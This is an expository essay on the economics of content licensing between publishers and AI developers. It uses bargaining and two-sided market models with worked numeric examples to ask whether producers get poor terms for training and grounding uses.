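# Bargaining Power Between Content Producers and AI Developers

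## What AI developers take from content producers, and what would count as a bad deal

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models and sell products that run on them, depend on text, images, music and news from content producers such as news publishers, authors, record labels, image makers and the owners of online forums. At first, developers mostly copied what they found on the open web without paying. Licensing became a visible business in mid-2023, when the Associated Press, the American news agency, licensed part of its archive to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) treats that deal as groundbreaking. Many more agreements have followed, as have dozens of lawsuits over unpaid copying.

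Bargaining power is each side's ability to move the terms of an agreement in its own favour. Content producers are in an unusual position because many of them rely on the companies they bargain with to reach an audience. Google, for example, sends readers to newspapers and also trains models on their pages. Economists call businesses that connect two groups in this way two-sided platforms, and part of their theory suggests that a group with no other route to its audience will get poor terms. Whether that holds for AI depends first on what the producers are selling and on what "poor" means.

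### One article, three uses

A newspaper article can enter an AI product through training, fine-tuning or grounding, and each asks something different of the newspaper.

Training builds the model itself, which consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains that the developer starts with random numbers, runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the numbers to improve the result, and repeats. The only thing the developer needs from the producer is a copy of the archive. The developer may delete that copy afterwards, but the Office notes that major developers often keep their training sets for later projects, so one copy can be used to train several generations of models.

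Fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose, such as teaching the model to summarise or to follow instructions. It takes far less material than the initial training, and developers choose that material more carefully, which ought to favour well-edited work over bulk web text. For the producer, the sale is much the same as for training, because the producer hands over a copy once. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed rules on Google's use of web content in June 2026, and its *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* count fine-tuning as training.

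Grounding, also called retrieval, happens after training, when a user asks a question. The system fetches current pages and bases its answer on them. In an example from the Copyright Office, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude can write several search queries, send them to an outside search engine, retrieve the full text of the top articles, including ones from CBS and Billboard, and use that text to answer.

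Grounding gives a producer something to sell repeatedly, because a model's training data doesn't cover later events. A web consultant quoted in Digiday's *WTF is AI 'grounding' licensing* puts that gap at up to six months, so a system needs publishers' recent articles to answer a question about last week's summit, and will need new articles for next week's questions. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes the difference between training and grounding as one between a corpus, a large body of data valued for its scale and variety, and a stream, a continuous feed that the seller charges for by flow or access. Digiday describes a corresponding shift in contracts from lump sums and fixed fees for training towards payment per use, per query or per crawl (one automated visit that copies a page), or a share of advertising revenue.

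Recurring sales are less secure than they sound. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a media company, told Digiday that AI systems sometimes copied the same piece thousands of times a day, but conceded that developers might eventually manage with one copy. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026), a guest essay on a publishing blog, attributes the recent deals to strategic budgets and investor subsidy and doubts that they will become regular income. However, the academic publisher Wiley describes a "rapidly expanding recurring stream" of AI revenue in its results for the 2026 financial year, *Research and AI Momentum, Record Margins and Cash Flow Growth*. Wiley was describing its own business to investors, but its report is some evidence that buyers come back.

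AI developers also return to websites for more training text. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, classified 79 percent of requests from AI crawlers as training in July 2025, up from 72 percent a year earlier, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for getting automated visitors to ask permission and pay. Developers presumably return because new models need new text, but they still need to copy an old archive only once.

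A producer's bargaining power depends most on what it can take back. Under the CMA's rules, a publisher can withhold individual pages from the grounding of Google's AI search features. It can also withhold its content from future training, but Google does not have to remove what its models have already learned from it. So a producer that sells an archive for training loses its leverage over that archive on delivery, while one that supplies content for grounding can still threaten to stop.

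Publishers asked the CMA for a separate control over each use of their content, arguing that they would then have more to bargain with. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google objected that publishers would free-ride by accepting grounding for the traffic while refusing the training that makes the product possible. The CMA settled on a separate control for grounding inside Google Search and a single control for everything else. Brookings' commentary *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) starts from nearly the same premise as Google but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that retrieval is useless without a trained model, so a developer that pays only for grounding gets the training for free. Grounding does depend on training, but that is little help in setting a price. Producers can't refuse copies that developers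 already hold, which weakens their position in new negotiations over old archives.

### Pages in exchange for readers

For about twenty-five years, the open web ran on barter. Search engines copied publishers' pages without paying and listed them in their results, and readers followed the links back to the publishers' sites, which earned money from advertising and subscriptions. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) describes the arrangement in these terms, and *The Tiger Awakes*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, calls it a quid pro quo. The rate of exchange can be measured as the number of pages a search engine copies for each visitor it sends. Brookings gives a ratio of two to one for the early years of Google's news indexing, and *terms.txt* gives about five to one for conventional search more recently.

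AI answers send websites fewer readers in return for copying their pages, because users can read the answer without visiting the site. Copying pages for training sends back no readers. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American desktop users from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions involved a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. The comparison is rough, because sessions and queries are different units and some ChatGPT conversations never use the web, but it reflects the traffic websites actually receive.

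Once visits no longer pay for the copying, the two sides have to agree on a price.

### Splitting the gain

In the simplest model of a negotiation, two sides can make more together if they agree than they would in total if they didn't. Each side's outside option is what it gets without a deal. If they agree, each side gets the value of its outside option plus half of the gain from agreeing.

Suppose a publisher and a developer are negotiating a one-year deal to ground the developer's product in the publisher's articles. The articles would add $10 million to the product's earnings and cost the publisher $2 million, because some readers would read the product's answer instead of visiting the site. If talks fail, nothing changes for either. The publisher will therefore accept no less than $2 million, and the developer will pay no more than $10 million. If they split the $8 million gain equally,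 each gets $4 million and the price is $6 million.

Now suppose the outside options are different. The developer could earn $7 million of that $10 million by using other publishers' articles for free, so it will pay at most $3 million for these. It also runs the search engine that sends readers to the publisher, and the publisher would lose $3 million worth of readers if it refused the licence. Refusing now costs the publisher more than licensing does, so it would sign even if it had to pay $1 million.

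| Situation | Least the publisher accepts | Most the developer pays | Price at an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has an alternative | $2m | $10m | $6m |
| Other articles can supply $7m of the $10m | $2m | $3m | $2.5m |
| As above, and refusal costs the publisher $3m | −$1m | $3m | $1m |

The price is always midway between the least the publisher would accept, *l* − *r*, and the most the developer would pay, *v* − *a*, which gives ½[(*l* − *r*) + (*v* − *a*)]. Here *v* is what the content earns the developer, *a* is what the developer could earn with substitutes, *l* is the publisher's loss from the licence, and *r* is its loss from refusing.

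In the last row, the publisher accepts $1 million for something that costs it $2 million. It signs because it would lose $3 million without a deal and loses only $1 million with one. The developer makes $9 million instead of $7 million. Each is $2 million better off than without a deal, so they split the gain equally even though the publisher loses money.

The two sides need not split the gain from a deal equally. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models creators who negotiate through one intermediary with a single AI firm, using the general form of Nash bargaining. The parties choose the terms that maximise (creators' gain)^α × (developer's gain)^(1−α), where each gain is measured against that side's outside option and α, between 0 and 1, is the creators' collective bargaining power. When the parties can pay each other, α is the creators' share of the total gain, and α = ½ gives an equal split.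 In the last row of the table, the price reaches its maximum of $3 million at α = 1, while at α = 0 the publisher pays $1 million to be included. Bargaining power moves the price only within the range set by the outside options. The model takes α as given and does not explain where bargaining power comes from.

Another reason for low prices is buyer power, a buyer's ability to pay less than it would in a competitive market because sellers have few other buyers. Monopsony is the case of a single buyer. A farmer with a second mill nearby can turn the first one down. Content is a little different because copying does not use it up (economists call such goods nonrival, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas treat this as a basic property of data). A publisher can license the same articles to several developers, so a second developer mostly adds a second sale. It improves the publisher's bargaining position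 with the first developer only if somebody wants exclusivity or the first developer fears being the one without the articles.

### Three tests of a poor price

The CMA has said it may go further if its first rules do not get publishers "a fair exchange of value" from Google. Enforcing that requires a standard for what counts as fair, and at least three are available.

One test of a bad deal is whether it pays the producer less than the producer loses from the use. Few people would dispute this test, but it is hard to apply. The Copyright Office sorts the market harm from training into lost sales, market dilution (AI-made works crowding the market for human ones) and lost licensing opportunities. Lost licence income is hard to measure because one must already know what a licence would fetch. Readers may also leave a site because of AI answers that draw on other publishers' articles, in which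 case the site loses little from its own licence but a lot from all the publishers' licences together.

Economists judge a deal against the competitive price, which is what the producer would get if many developers wanted the content and none of them could dictate terms. A developer with buyer power pays less than this. The competitive price is hard to determine. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that transactions are still mostly private and tailor-made, and that the same data is worth different amounts to different buyers, depending on what data each already has.

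By another test, terms are unfavourable if they pay less than the content adds to the product. Brookings complains that most negotiations price only the traffic a publisher has lost and ignore what its work contributed to the model's language and reasoning, its facts and how current they are. It puts no figures on these contributions. Contribution can also mean two things. A producer's marginal contribution is how much worse the product becomes when only that producer's content is removed. The contribution of all producers together is how much worse it becomes when all their content is removed, which may be vastly more.

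The publisher in the second row of the table receives $2.5 million, and whether that is a bad deal depends on the test. The licence costs the publisher $2 million, so the deal passes the loss test. If similar publishers get $2.2 million where several developers compete for their articles, it also passes the competitive price test. But the product earns $3 million more with these articles than with the substitutes, so the deal fails the marginal contribution test. It falls much further short of the $10 million that the articles would add if there were no substitutes. A developer could call this deal generous and a publisher could call it exploitative, and both could have their numbers right. The $1 million deal in the last row fails every test.

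### The prediction

The claim to test is that producers will accept poor terms because the developer controls access to users. On this argument, users settle on one or two search engines and AI assistants, so a producer that wants to reach them has to deal with the companies that run those services. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. A producer that refused a developer's terms would lose that developer's users.

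Brookings describes a version of this as a "double bind", because the companies whose AI products drain traffic from publishers are also building the licensing marketplaces that publishers turn to for replacement income. The CMA accepts at least part of this diagnosis. It concluded that publishers have no realistic choice but to let Google crawl their pages, and it speaks of an imbalance of bargaining power between them. Brookings also argues that producers have more bargaining power than they use, because AI systems degrade without a steady supply of good human work. That may well be true of producers as a group, but it doesn't much help the single publisher in the table's second row, whose developer can get most of what it needs elsewhere.

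That second row also shows that a low price does not by itself confirm the prediction. The publisher there does badly because other people's articles are nearly as good, and the developer has no control over users' access to anything. Control over users enters only in the third row, where its distinctive sign is a payment smaller than the publisher's loss from the use of its articles. A publisher with nothing to lose from refusing would never accept such a payment, unless the developer would use the articles even without a licence. In that case the publisher suffers the loss either way, and any payment is better than none.

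## Two-sided markets: why one side can be left with none of the gain

Each group on a two-sided platform joins partly because the other group is there. Players buy a games console for its games, and studios write games for consoles that many players own. The console maker can charge the players, the studios or both, and it often does best by charging one group very little or even paying it to join. The idea of a competitive bottleneck comes from the analysis of this pricing choice, which economists worked out in the early 2000s for businesses such as payment cards, newspapers and shopping malls.

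Papers on two-sided markets usually call the two groups buyers and sellers. Here the buyers are people who use a search engine or an AI assistant, and the sellers are content producers, even if no money passes between them. The price a seller pays the platform can be negative, meaning the platform pays the seller. So the theory also covers publishers who expect to receive money, and a "high price" for a publisher may just mean that the platform pays it little.

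### One price, two payers

Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, start with a single platform that charges both sides for each transaction. Payment cards fit this best: a transaction happens when a shopper pays by card instead of in cash. The platform's profit is

(*p*_B + *p*_S − *c*) × *D*_B × *D*_S

where *p*_B is the buyer's fee, *p*_S is the seller's fee and *c* is what a transaction costs the platform. *D*_B is the share of buyers who will use the card at their fee, and *D*_S is the share of sellers who will accept it at theirs. The formula multiplies the two shares because a transaction needs a willing person on each side.

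The total price, *p* = *p*_B + *p*_S, follows the ordinary monopoly rule, (*p* − *c*)/*p* = 1/η. Here η is the sum of the two sides' price elasticities, each the percentage by which that side's demand falls when its price rises by one percent. Unlike an ordinary monopolist, the platform also has to divide the total between the two sides. It sets *p*_B/η_B = *p*_S/η_S, so that raising either side's price by a cent would lose the same number of transactions.

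Suppose paying by card is worth between 0 and 10 cents to shoppers and between 0 and 20 cents to shops, with every value in those ranges equally common, and each transaction costs the card platform 3 cents. The most profitable total fee is 12 cents, of which the shopper pays 1 and the shop pays 11. At those fees, 90 percent of shoppers and 45 percent of shops take part, so shoppers use the card for 40.5 percent of possible purchases. If each side paid 6 cents, the total fee would be the same, but shoppers would use the card for only 28 percent.

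The burden falls on different sides in different industries. Rochet and Tirole describe console makers that use the console as a loss leader and collect royalties from games studios. Microsoft did the reverse with Windows, making its money on users and spending heavily on support for software developers. Newspapers have mostly used readers to attract advertisers. The basic theory does not imply that sellers in particular will be treated badly. For that to happen, the two sides must also differ in how many platforms they join.

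### Armstrong's three cases

Armstrong (2005), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, which became a journal article in 2006, compares three situations: a monopoly platform, competing platforms where everyone must choose one, and competing platforms where one group joins all of them. For the monopoly, Jullien, Pavan and Rysman (2021), in *Two-sided Markets, Pricing, and Network Effects*, present Armstrong's pricing rule in a form close to this:

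*P*_i = *c*_i − γ_j *q*_j + μ_i

Here *i* is the side whose price the platform is setting, and *j* is the other side. *P*_i is what each member of side *i* pays to join, and *c*_i is what it costs the platform to serve that member. γ_j is what each member of side *j* gains when one more member joins side *i*, and *q*_j is the number of members on side *j*. The last term, μ_i, is the monopolist's markup. It equals the number of members on side *i* divided by the number who would leave if the price rose by a dollar, so it is large when few of them would leave.

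The middle term makes the market two-sided. Suppose a shopping mall admits one more shop, and each of its 200,000 regular visitors values that shop at 10 cents a year. The mall could charge every visitor 10 cents more for parking without losing any of them, so the shop is worth $20,000 to the mall before it pays any rent. If the shop costs the mall $5,000 to serve and the markup is $9,000, its rent is $5,000 − $20,000 + $9,000 = −$6,000, which means the mall pays the shop $6,000 to open.

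Even this monopolist leaves some shops with part of the gain. It charges all shops the same, so the charge must be low enough for the most reluctant shop it wants to admit. Shops that gain more from being there keep the difference.

Now suppose there are two platforms, and each buyer and each seller has to choose one. Belleflamme and Peitz (2016), in *Platforms and network effects*, set out Armstrong's model of this case and find that a seller pays

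*m*_s = *c*_s + τ_s − *u*

where *c*_s is the cost of serving a seller, τ_s is how strongly sellers prefer one platform to the other for reasons unrelated to price, and *u* is what a buyer gains from each seller. The seller's own earnings from reaching buyers don't appear in the formula. If every reader became twice as valuable to publishers, neither platform could charge publishers more, because the other would undercut it.

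In the third case, the competitive bottleneck, sellers may join both platforms while buyers still choose one. The seller's fee on each platform becomes

*m*_s = ½(*r*_s + *c*_s) + ¼(π − *u*)

where *r*_s is what a seller gets from membership even with no buyers there, and π is what it earns from each buyer it reaches. This time the seller's earnings are in the formula. When readers become more valuable to publishers, the platforms raise their charges and take part of the increase.

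### Why a rival's better offer doesn't help

Suppose two AI assistants have 10 million users each and no users in common, and a publisher gains $0.03 a year from each user who can see its work cited. Joining either assistant is then worth $300,000 a year to the publisher.

If the publisher had to pick one assistant, the two would undercut each other to win it. One might ask for $200,000 and the other $150,000, and the price would keep falling until one could go no lower.

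If the publisher can join both assistants, they stop competing on price for it. If the second assistant cuts its charge to $50,000, the publisher joins, but it will still pay the first up to $300,000 because it can't reach the first assistant's users through the second. The first therefore has no reason to match the cut, and the second had no reason to make it, so each can charge as much as it would if the other didn't exist.

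The assistants do have to compete for users, because each user picks only one. With a hundred publishers like this one, each user brings in $3 a year in publishers' fees, so either assistant would accept a loss of up to $3 a year on serving a user to win that user. Competition then passes the publishers' money on to users as a free or better service.

Armstrong writes that a seller who wants to reach a single-homing user has "no choice but to deal with that agent's chosen platform" (quoted in Belleflamme and Peitz, *Platform Competition*, 2018). He adds that platforms charge so much for this access that fewer sellers join than would be best for all parties taken together. The platforms may still make little profit, because they may spend what they take from sellers on winning users. An AI developer could therefore be a bottleneck for publishers even while losing money.

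In *Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts*, Armstrong and Wright (2007) reach the starkest version of this result. They assume that sellers regard the platforms as interchangeable while buyers have preferences between them, and they derive from this that sellers join several platforms and buyers only one. Platforms subsidise buyers and don't compete directly for sellers, who keep none of the gains from trade. Sellers still join more than one platform because doing so leaves them no worse off, like the publisher in the example above that pays $300,000 to each assistant. Armstrong and Wright also examine exclusive contracts, which would stop sellers from joining both platforms.

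When a seller supplies goods, the platform usually pays the seller, and Armstrong's closest example is the supermarket. Suppose most households do their weekly shopping at just one chain each, while a jam maker wants to sell through every chain. The jam maker can then reach each chain's shoppers only through that chain, which can push the wholesale price down until the jam is barely worth supplying. A better price from a rival chain doesn't help, because the rival sells to other households.

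The comparison has two weak points. First, a company that buys goods wholesale and resells them is closer to an ordinary one-sided business, as Jullien and colleagues point out, because the supplier gets its money whether or not shoppers turn up. They add that a long relationship, or a contract that makes the supplier take back unsold stock, gives the supplier an interest in the shop's success again. Second, a jam maker whose factory is running at full capacity will refuse any chain that pays less than the others, because a jar sold to one chain can't be sold to another. A publisher lacks this defence because its articles never run out.

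### An assistant with 50 million users

Suppose an assistant has 50 million users who use no other assistant. Being cited there is worth $0.02 per user a year to a publisher, because some users click through and a few subscribe. The assistant's answers also replace some visits to the publisher's site, which costs the publisher $0.05 per user a year. If the publisher refuses a licence, the assistant stops using its articles and the lost visits return.

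| | Per user | 50 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from citations | $0.02 | $1.0m |
| Loss from fewer visits | −$0.05 | −$2.5m |
| Lowest payment the publisher accepts | $0.03 | $1.5m |
| Publisher's net gain at that payment | $0 | $0 |

A payment of $1.5 million leaves the publisher no better or worse off, because the visits it lost were worth $2.5 million and access to the assistant's users is worth $1 million. If citations were worth $0.06 per user, the publisher would pay up to $500,000 to be included, much as games studios pay console makers.

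An offer from another assistant doesn't raise the price the publisher would accept from the first. If a rival with 30 million different users pays the publisher $2 million, the publisher gains $1.1 million from that deal after its own costs, but it would still accept $1.5 million from the first assistant.

The figure also does not depend on what the articles earn. If they bring the assistant $4 million a year, the deal creates a gain of $2.5 million, but the publisher is still paid $1.5 million and gets none of that gain. If the two sides split the gain equally, the publisher would be paid $2.75 million. The difference comes from who sets the price. In the bottleneck models, platforms announce their terms and each seller then accepts or refuses them. This corresponds to α = 0 in the Nash bargaining formula, where the developer has all the bargaining power. That is a reasonable description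 of a small website that has to accept standard terms, but it fits less well when a large news group's lawyers negotiate for months.

The bottleneck alone can reduce a publisher's gain to zero, but pushing it below zero requires some other leverage over the publisher, such as control of its search traffic.

### When sellers keep more

Armstrong and Wright's result, in which sellers get none of the gain, is an extreme case. Sellers can keep some of the gain when a platform needs to attract reluctant ones. In the 2016 survey by Belleflamme and Peitz, sellers differ in how well each platform suits them, but a platform charges them all the same fee. To bring in more sellers, it has to lower the fee for everyone, and those who would have joined anyway keep the saving. A developer that negotiates each licence separately can avoid this by offering each producer close to the minimum it would accept,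 provided the developer can guess that minimum. Most data deals are private and tailor-made, so AI licensing may be closer to the extreme case.

Microsoft charged users for Windows and gave software developers access free or cheaply, although most people used one operating system while developers wrote for several. A simple reading of the bottleneck model would predict high fees for developers. The 2018 paper by Belleflamme and Peitz shows that Microsoft's pricing fits the model. In the bottleneck formula, the fee is lower when each seller adds more value for a buyer (*u*). Microsoft had the power to charge developers a lot, but every good program made Windows easier to sell. So a platform may pay some sellers well and still control access to its users.

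Belleflamme and Peitz also dispute the usual view that joining several platforms harms the side that does it. They compare a market where sellers must choose one platform with a market where sellers may join both. Buyers choose one platform in both markets. An example using their formulas shows how everybody can gain. Suppose that serving members costs the platforms nothing, and that a seller gets 5 from joining a platform even if it meets no buyers. Access to every buyer is worth 1 more to a seller, and access to every seller is worth 1 to a buyer. Sellers have strong preferences between the platforms (τ_s = 4) and buyers have weak ones (τ_b = 1).

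| | Sellers must choose one platform | Sellers may join both |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's fee on each platform | 3 | 2.5 |
| Share of all sellers on each platform | 50% | 75% |
| Buyer's fee | 0 | 0.125 |
| Each platform's profit | 1.5 | 1.94 |

Sellers pay a lower fee on each platform, and half of them now join both. Buyers pay 0.125 more, but they can deal with three quarters of the sellers instead of half, which is worth an extra 0.25 to them. The platforms' profits rise too.

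When sellers can join both platforms, the fee falls because a price cut attracts more of them. Each platform only has to make a second membership worth its price. When sellers must choose one platform, a platform can gain another seller only by winning it from a rival that suits that seller better. Lowering the fee then attracts few sellers, so the platform prefers to keep it high.

This favourable result requires τ_s to be larger than *u*, meaning that sellers care more about which platform they are on than buyers care about each seller. Otherwise sellers pay more than before, and those who join both platforms would have been better off in a market that limited them to one. Apart from the audience and the money, a publisher probably has little reason to prefer one assistant to another, so its situation is closer to Armstrong and Wright's interchangeable platforms than to the example in the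 table.

Sellers do better when buyers use several platforms. Rochet and Tirole measure this with a single-homing index, the share of a platform's buyers that a seller would lose by leaving it. When the index is 0, all of those buyers can still deal with the seller elsewhere, so the seller can safely turn down the more expensive platform. Their example is American Express, which had long charged shops much more than Visa or MasterCard did because its customers, especially those with corporate cards, were attractive to shops. During the 1990s more of these customers also got a Visa card or MasterCard, and the gap narrowed. Rochet and Tirole present this as casual evidence, not as a test.

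The same thing can happen with the 50 million users. Suppose 30 million of them also use a second assistant, which pays the publisher $0.06 a year for each user it serves with the publisher's articles. Suppose these people get the articles from the first assistant if it has them and from the second if it doesn't. By licensing the first assistant, the publisher gives up $0.06 for each of the 30 million, or $1.8 million. Citations and lost visits are the same whichever assistant they use, so they cancel out. The publisher still needs $0.03 for each of the other 20 million users, or $600,000. Its articles are no better than before, but the first assistant now has to compete with the second for them, so the publisher's lowest acceptable payment rises from $1.5 million to $2.4 million.

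Captive users can also help sellers. Rochet and Tirole find that when buyers will stay with a platform whatever it charges, the platform raises the buyers' price. Each transaction then earns more, so the platform has a reason to lower the sellers' price and get more transactions. Their example is American online debit cards. Consumers already had bank cards that would work, so the debit networks didn't need to attract them, and charged shops low fees to encourage them to install the necessary keypads. The outcome is less certain when platforms compete, because a seller also loses more by leaving when buyers are loyal. The platform also has to be able to charge its captive users more, which is harder for a free service.

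The bottleneck models also leave out sellers whose products would make users switch platforms. When Microsoft launched its Xbox console in 2001, Sony's PlayStation 2 dominated the market and Microsoft needed games. It gave developers familiar tools and a free prototype kit, and planned to earn its money from royalties. According to Rochet and Tirole, Electronic Arts, which made the FIFA football games and SimCity, still won special conditions from Microsoft. The standard model assumes that each seller is too small for its absence to change anyone's choice of platform, which fits Electronic Arts poorly.

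A publisher in that position could bargain in a way that the publisher in the 50-million-user example can't. Suppose 1 million of the assistant's users would leave if it lost the publisher's work, and each brings in $20 a year. The publisher would still accept as little as about $1.5 million, but the assistant would lose $20 million a year without the work.

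## Whether an AI developer is a two-sided platform

The bottleneck results apply to a business that two groups use to reach each other, and an AI developer may not be one. It may instead buy text and sell answers, as a bakery buys flour and sells bread, which would make it a one-sided business.

*The Antitrust Analysis of Multi-Sided Platform Businesses* (Evans and Schmalensee, 2013) uses OpenTable, an American restaurant-booking service, as an example of a two-sided platform. Diners book free and earn small rewards, while restaurants pay for the software and again for every diner who books through it. Diners want a wide choice of restaurants and restaurants want bookings, but neither group could easily arrange this without a go-between. The paper also quotes a test from a later paper by Rochet and Tirole, under which a market is two-sided if charging one side more and the other side less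 by the same amount changes the number of transactions.

OpenTable began as a one-sided business that sold table-management software to restaurants. It opened a booking site for diners only after enough restaurants in a city had signed up. A company can therefore become a platform over time, and it can act as a platform in some dealings and only as a buyer in others.

### The conditions of a bottleneck

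For a bottleneck to form, producers must gain from reaching the developer's users, and users must gain when more producers join. Users must also use only one assistant while producers deal with several, and the developer must set the terms for both groups.

Producers do gain from reaching users, but the gain per user is small. *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy's post for Cloudflare, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study of Google searches that produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link inside the summary 1 percent of the time and an ordinary result 8 percent of the time, about half as often as when no summary appeared. On those figures, 1,000 searches with a summary bring about 10 visits to all the cited sites together, while ordinary results lose about 80 visits compared with searches without one. A net loss to producers is compatible with the two-sided model. Evans and Schmalensee note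 that contact may benefit one group and harm the other, and a platform still creates value if the benefit is larger.

Whether users gain from an extra producer depends on what it makes. A diner on OpenTable sees a list of restaurants, but someone who asks an assistant a question sees one answer and may never learn how many publishers the developer has licensed. A tenth account of a summit will hardly improve an answer about it, but a source of map data or medical reference material could improve many answers. According to Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026), Microsoft is aiming its content marketplace at premium information of this sort, which isn't readily available for free.

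Single-homing is the least certain condition. The user numbers that AI companies announce don't show how common it is, because a person who uses three assistants is counted three times. Opening a second assistant costs nothing when both have free versions, but paid subscriptions, saved conversations and the assistant that comes with a phone all encourage people to stay with one. For a newspaper, single-homing depends on where people ask the questions that its articles could answer. Someone who writes code with one assistant and reads the news through another therefore single-homes as far as the newspaper is concerned.

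In the earlier example of an assistant with 50 million users, the least the publisher will accept rises by $30,000 for each million users who also use the rival, reaching $3 million if everybody uses both. The publisher's own website matters too, because the publisher can reach a subscriber who opens the newspaper's app every morning without the assistant, just as a restaurant can take a diner's booking by phone without OpenTable.

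The evidence that producers multi-home is better, at least for large ones. MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream* lists the Associated Press and the magazine group Condé Nast among the early adopters of Microsoft's marketplace. The Associated Press had licensed its archive to OpenAI in 2023, and Condé Nast has since signed a multi-year licence with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Most producers have no licence with anyone. The Open Markets Institute, in *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*, describes a few large deals at the top, a layer of marketplaces below them, and an unpaid majority. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations.

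Developers set the price that users pay, and they also set terms for many producers. A Google pilot pays websites whose content contributes to its AI features. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that about 100 publishers receive roughly 0.1% of their advertising revenue. A publisher with $50 million in advertising revenue would get $50,000. Meta announced new commercial terms in 2026, then postponed them by a month after publishers jointly objected to what the terms allowed it to do with their content, according to *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (Guaglione, 2026). Companies the size of Condé Nast can still negotiate their own contracts.

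### Training is a purchase

A producer that licenses its archive for training is paid for a copy. It gains nothing when the AI model attracts more users, and it may lose some readers to it. The users don't learn whose archive went into the training. The developer is buying an input, as a bakery buys flour, so the right economic model is buyer power rather than a two-sided platform.

Suppose a single developer wants archives from 100 publishers. The most willing would accept as little as $1,000, the next $2,000, and so on up to $100,000, and each archive is worth $60,000 to the developer. If it has to offer everyone the same price, its best offer is $30,000. Thirty publishers accept, and the developer gains $30,000 on each, or $900,000. Offering $40,000 would bring in ten more archives, but the developer would also pay $10,000 more for each of the first thirty, and its gain would fall to $800,000.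 By this calculation, which doesn't involve its users, the developer leaves out thirty publishers whose archives are worth at least as much to it as they would cost.

If developers' control over users held down the price of archives, a developer with a vast captive audience should pay less than one that sells models only to businesses. Buyer power, by contrast, could lead both to pay equally little. Prices for training may well be low, but the part of the prediction that depends on access to users doesn't hold here.

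The exception is a company that hosts producers' work and also trains on it. Reddit and Meta obtain training rights as a condition of using their services, so a person who refuses to let the company train on their work has to give up their audience there. Such a company's control over users does help it get training data cheaply.

### Grounding is a purchase with some readers attached

A developer acts more like a platform when it grounds answers in linked sources. When a user clicks through to a cited article, the developer has connected a reader with a publisher, as OpenTable connects diners with restaurants. If the user reads the answer and leaves, the developer has only used the article as an input. The Pew figures suggest that this second outcome is far more common, at least in Google's summaries.

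This limits how far the bottleneck can push the price down. In the 50-million-user example, the publisher loses $2.5 million in visits and gains $1 million from citations, so it accepts $1.5 million. If the citations were worthless, it would accept no less than $2.5 million, because it would lose nothing by refusing. A developer that sets the price can therefore pay less than the publisher's loss, but at most by the amount the citations are worth to the publisher. The fewer readers an assistant sends, the less its developer can extract by threatening to withhold them.

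According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a site that opts out of Google's AI search features gets no traffic from them, but Google won't count the choice against the site in its other search results. If that holds, a site that gets few readers from AI answers loses little by opting out.

For grounding, a weaker form of the prediction therefore holds. Publishers too small to negotiate can expect little more than the least they would accept, which may be less than the use costs them. The shortfall should be small unless the developer controls something else they depend on, such as the rest of their search traffic.

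### Marketplaces that sell to many developers

A marketplace that offers many producers' content to many developers is a platform in the full sense. Producers want plenty of buyers, developers want a wide choice of content, and both would rather not negotiate thousands of separate contracts.

Microsoft runs the Publisher Content Marketplace, where developers license content for grounding. In *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web*, Microsoft promises that publishers will set their own licensing terms, be paid for "delivered value" and see reports on how buyers use their work. Axios reports that Microsoft charges a technology fee, which it says it will keep low, and takes no cut of the transactions. As of April 2026, the first demand had come from Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, and the company was talking to other AI companies about joining.

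Cloudflare started with the sellers, as OpenTable did. More than 20 percent of the web sits behind its network, so it already had websites as customers when it launched Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) lets site owners set a price and choose which crawlers have to pay it. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on a guide from the advertising software organisation Prebid, puts the lowest price at a tenth of a cent per page. At that price, a million fetches would earn a site $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share. Cloudflare bills the AI company and pays the site, but it doesn't publish the size of its share and hasn't named any crawler that pays.

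A price per crawl is a crude measure of what a page is worth. A developer that stores a copy pays once, however many answers it bases on that copy. Conroy adds that more than half of the traffic from well-behaved crawlers recopies pages that haven't changed. Developers would cut those visits first if they had to pay, so a site couldn't count on its current crawl traffic turning into income.

In July 2026 Cloudflare began to turn Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use. The trade site PPC Land described the change as payment by citation in *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*, but in Conroy's account the search company Ceramic.ai pays when a publisher's content appears in its search results, whether or not an answer cites it. You.com lets AI agents buy single pieces of premium content as they need them. Conroy calls this an experiment. Site owners set the price under Pay Per Crawl, whereas under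 Pay Per Use AI companies bring their own payment models and site owners decide whether to join. Payment may follow the value of the work more closely, but the buyer now proposes the terms, as in the bottleneck models.

The Internet Licensing Collective, formerly RSL, sells access to all its members' content for one blanket fee that rises with the buyer's revenue. Its first customer is Yahoo, which needs the content for its AI search engine, Scout. In *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026), the collective's co-founder Doug Leeds argues that such a fee leaves room for new companies with little revenue yet. Leeds would not disclose what Yahoo pays.

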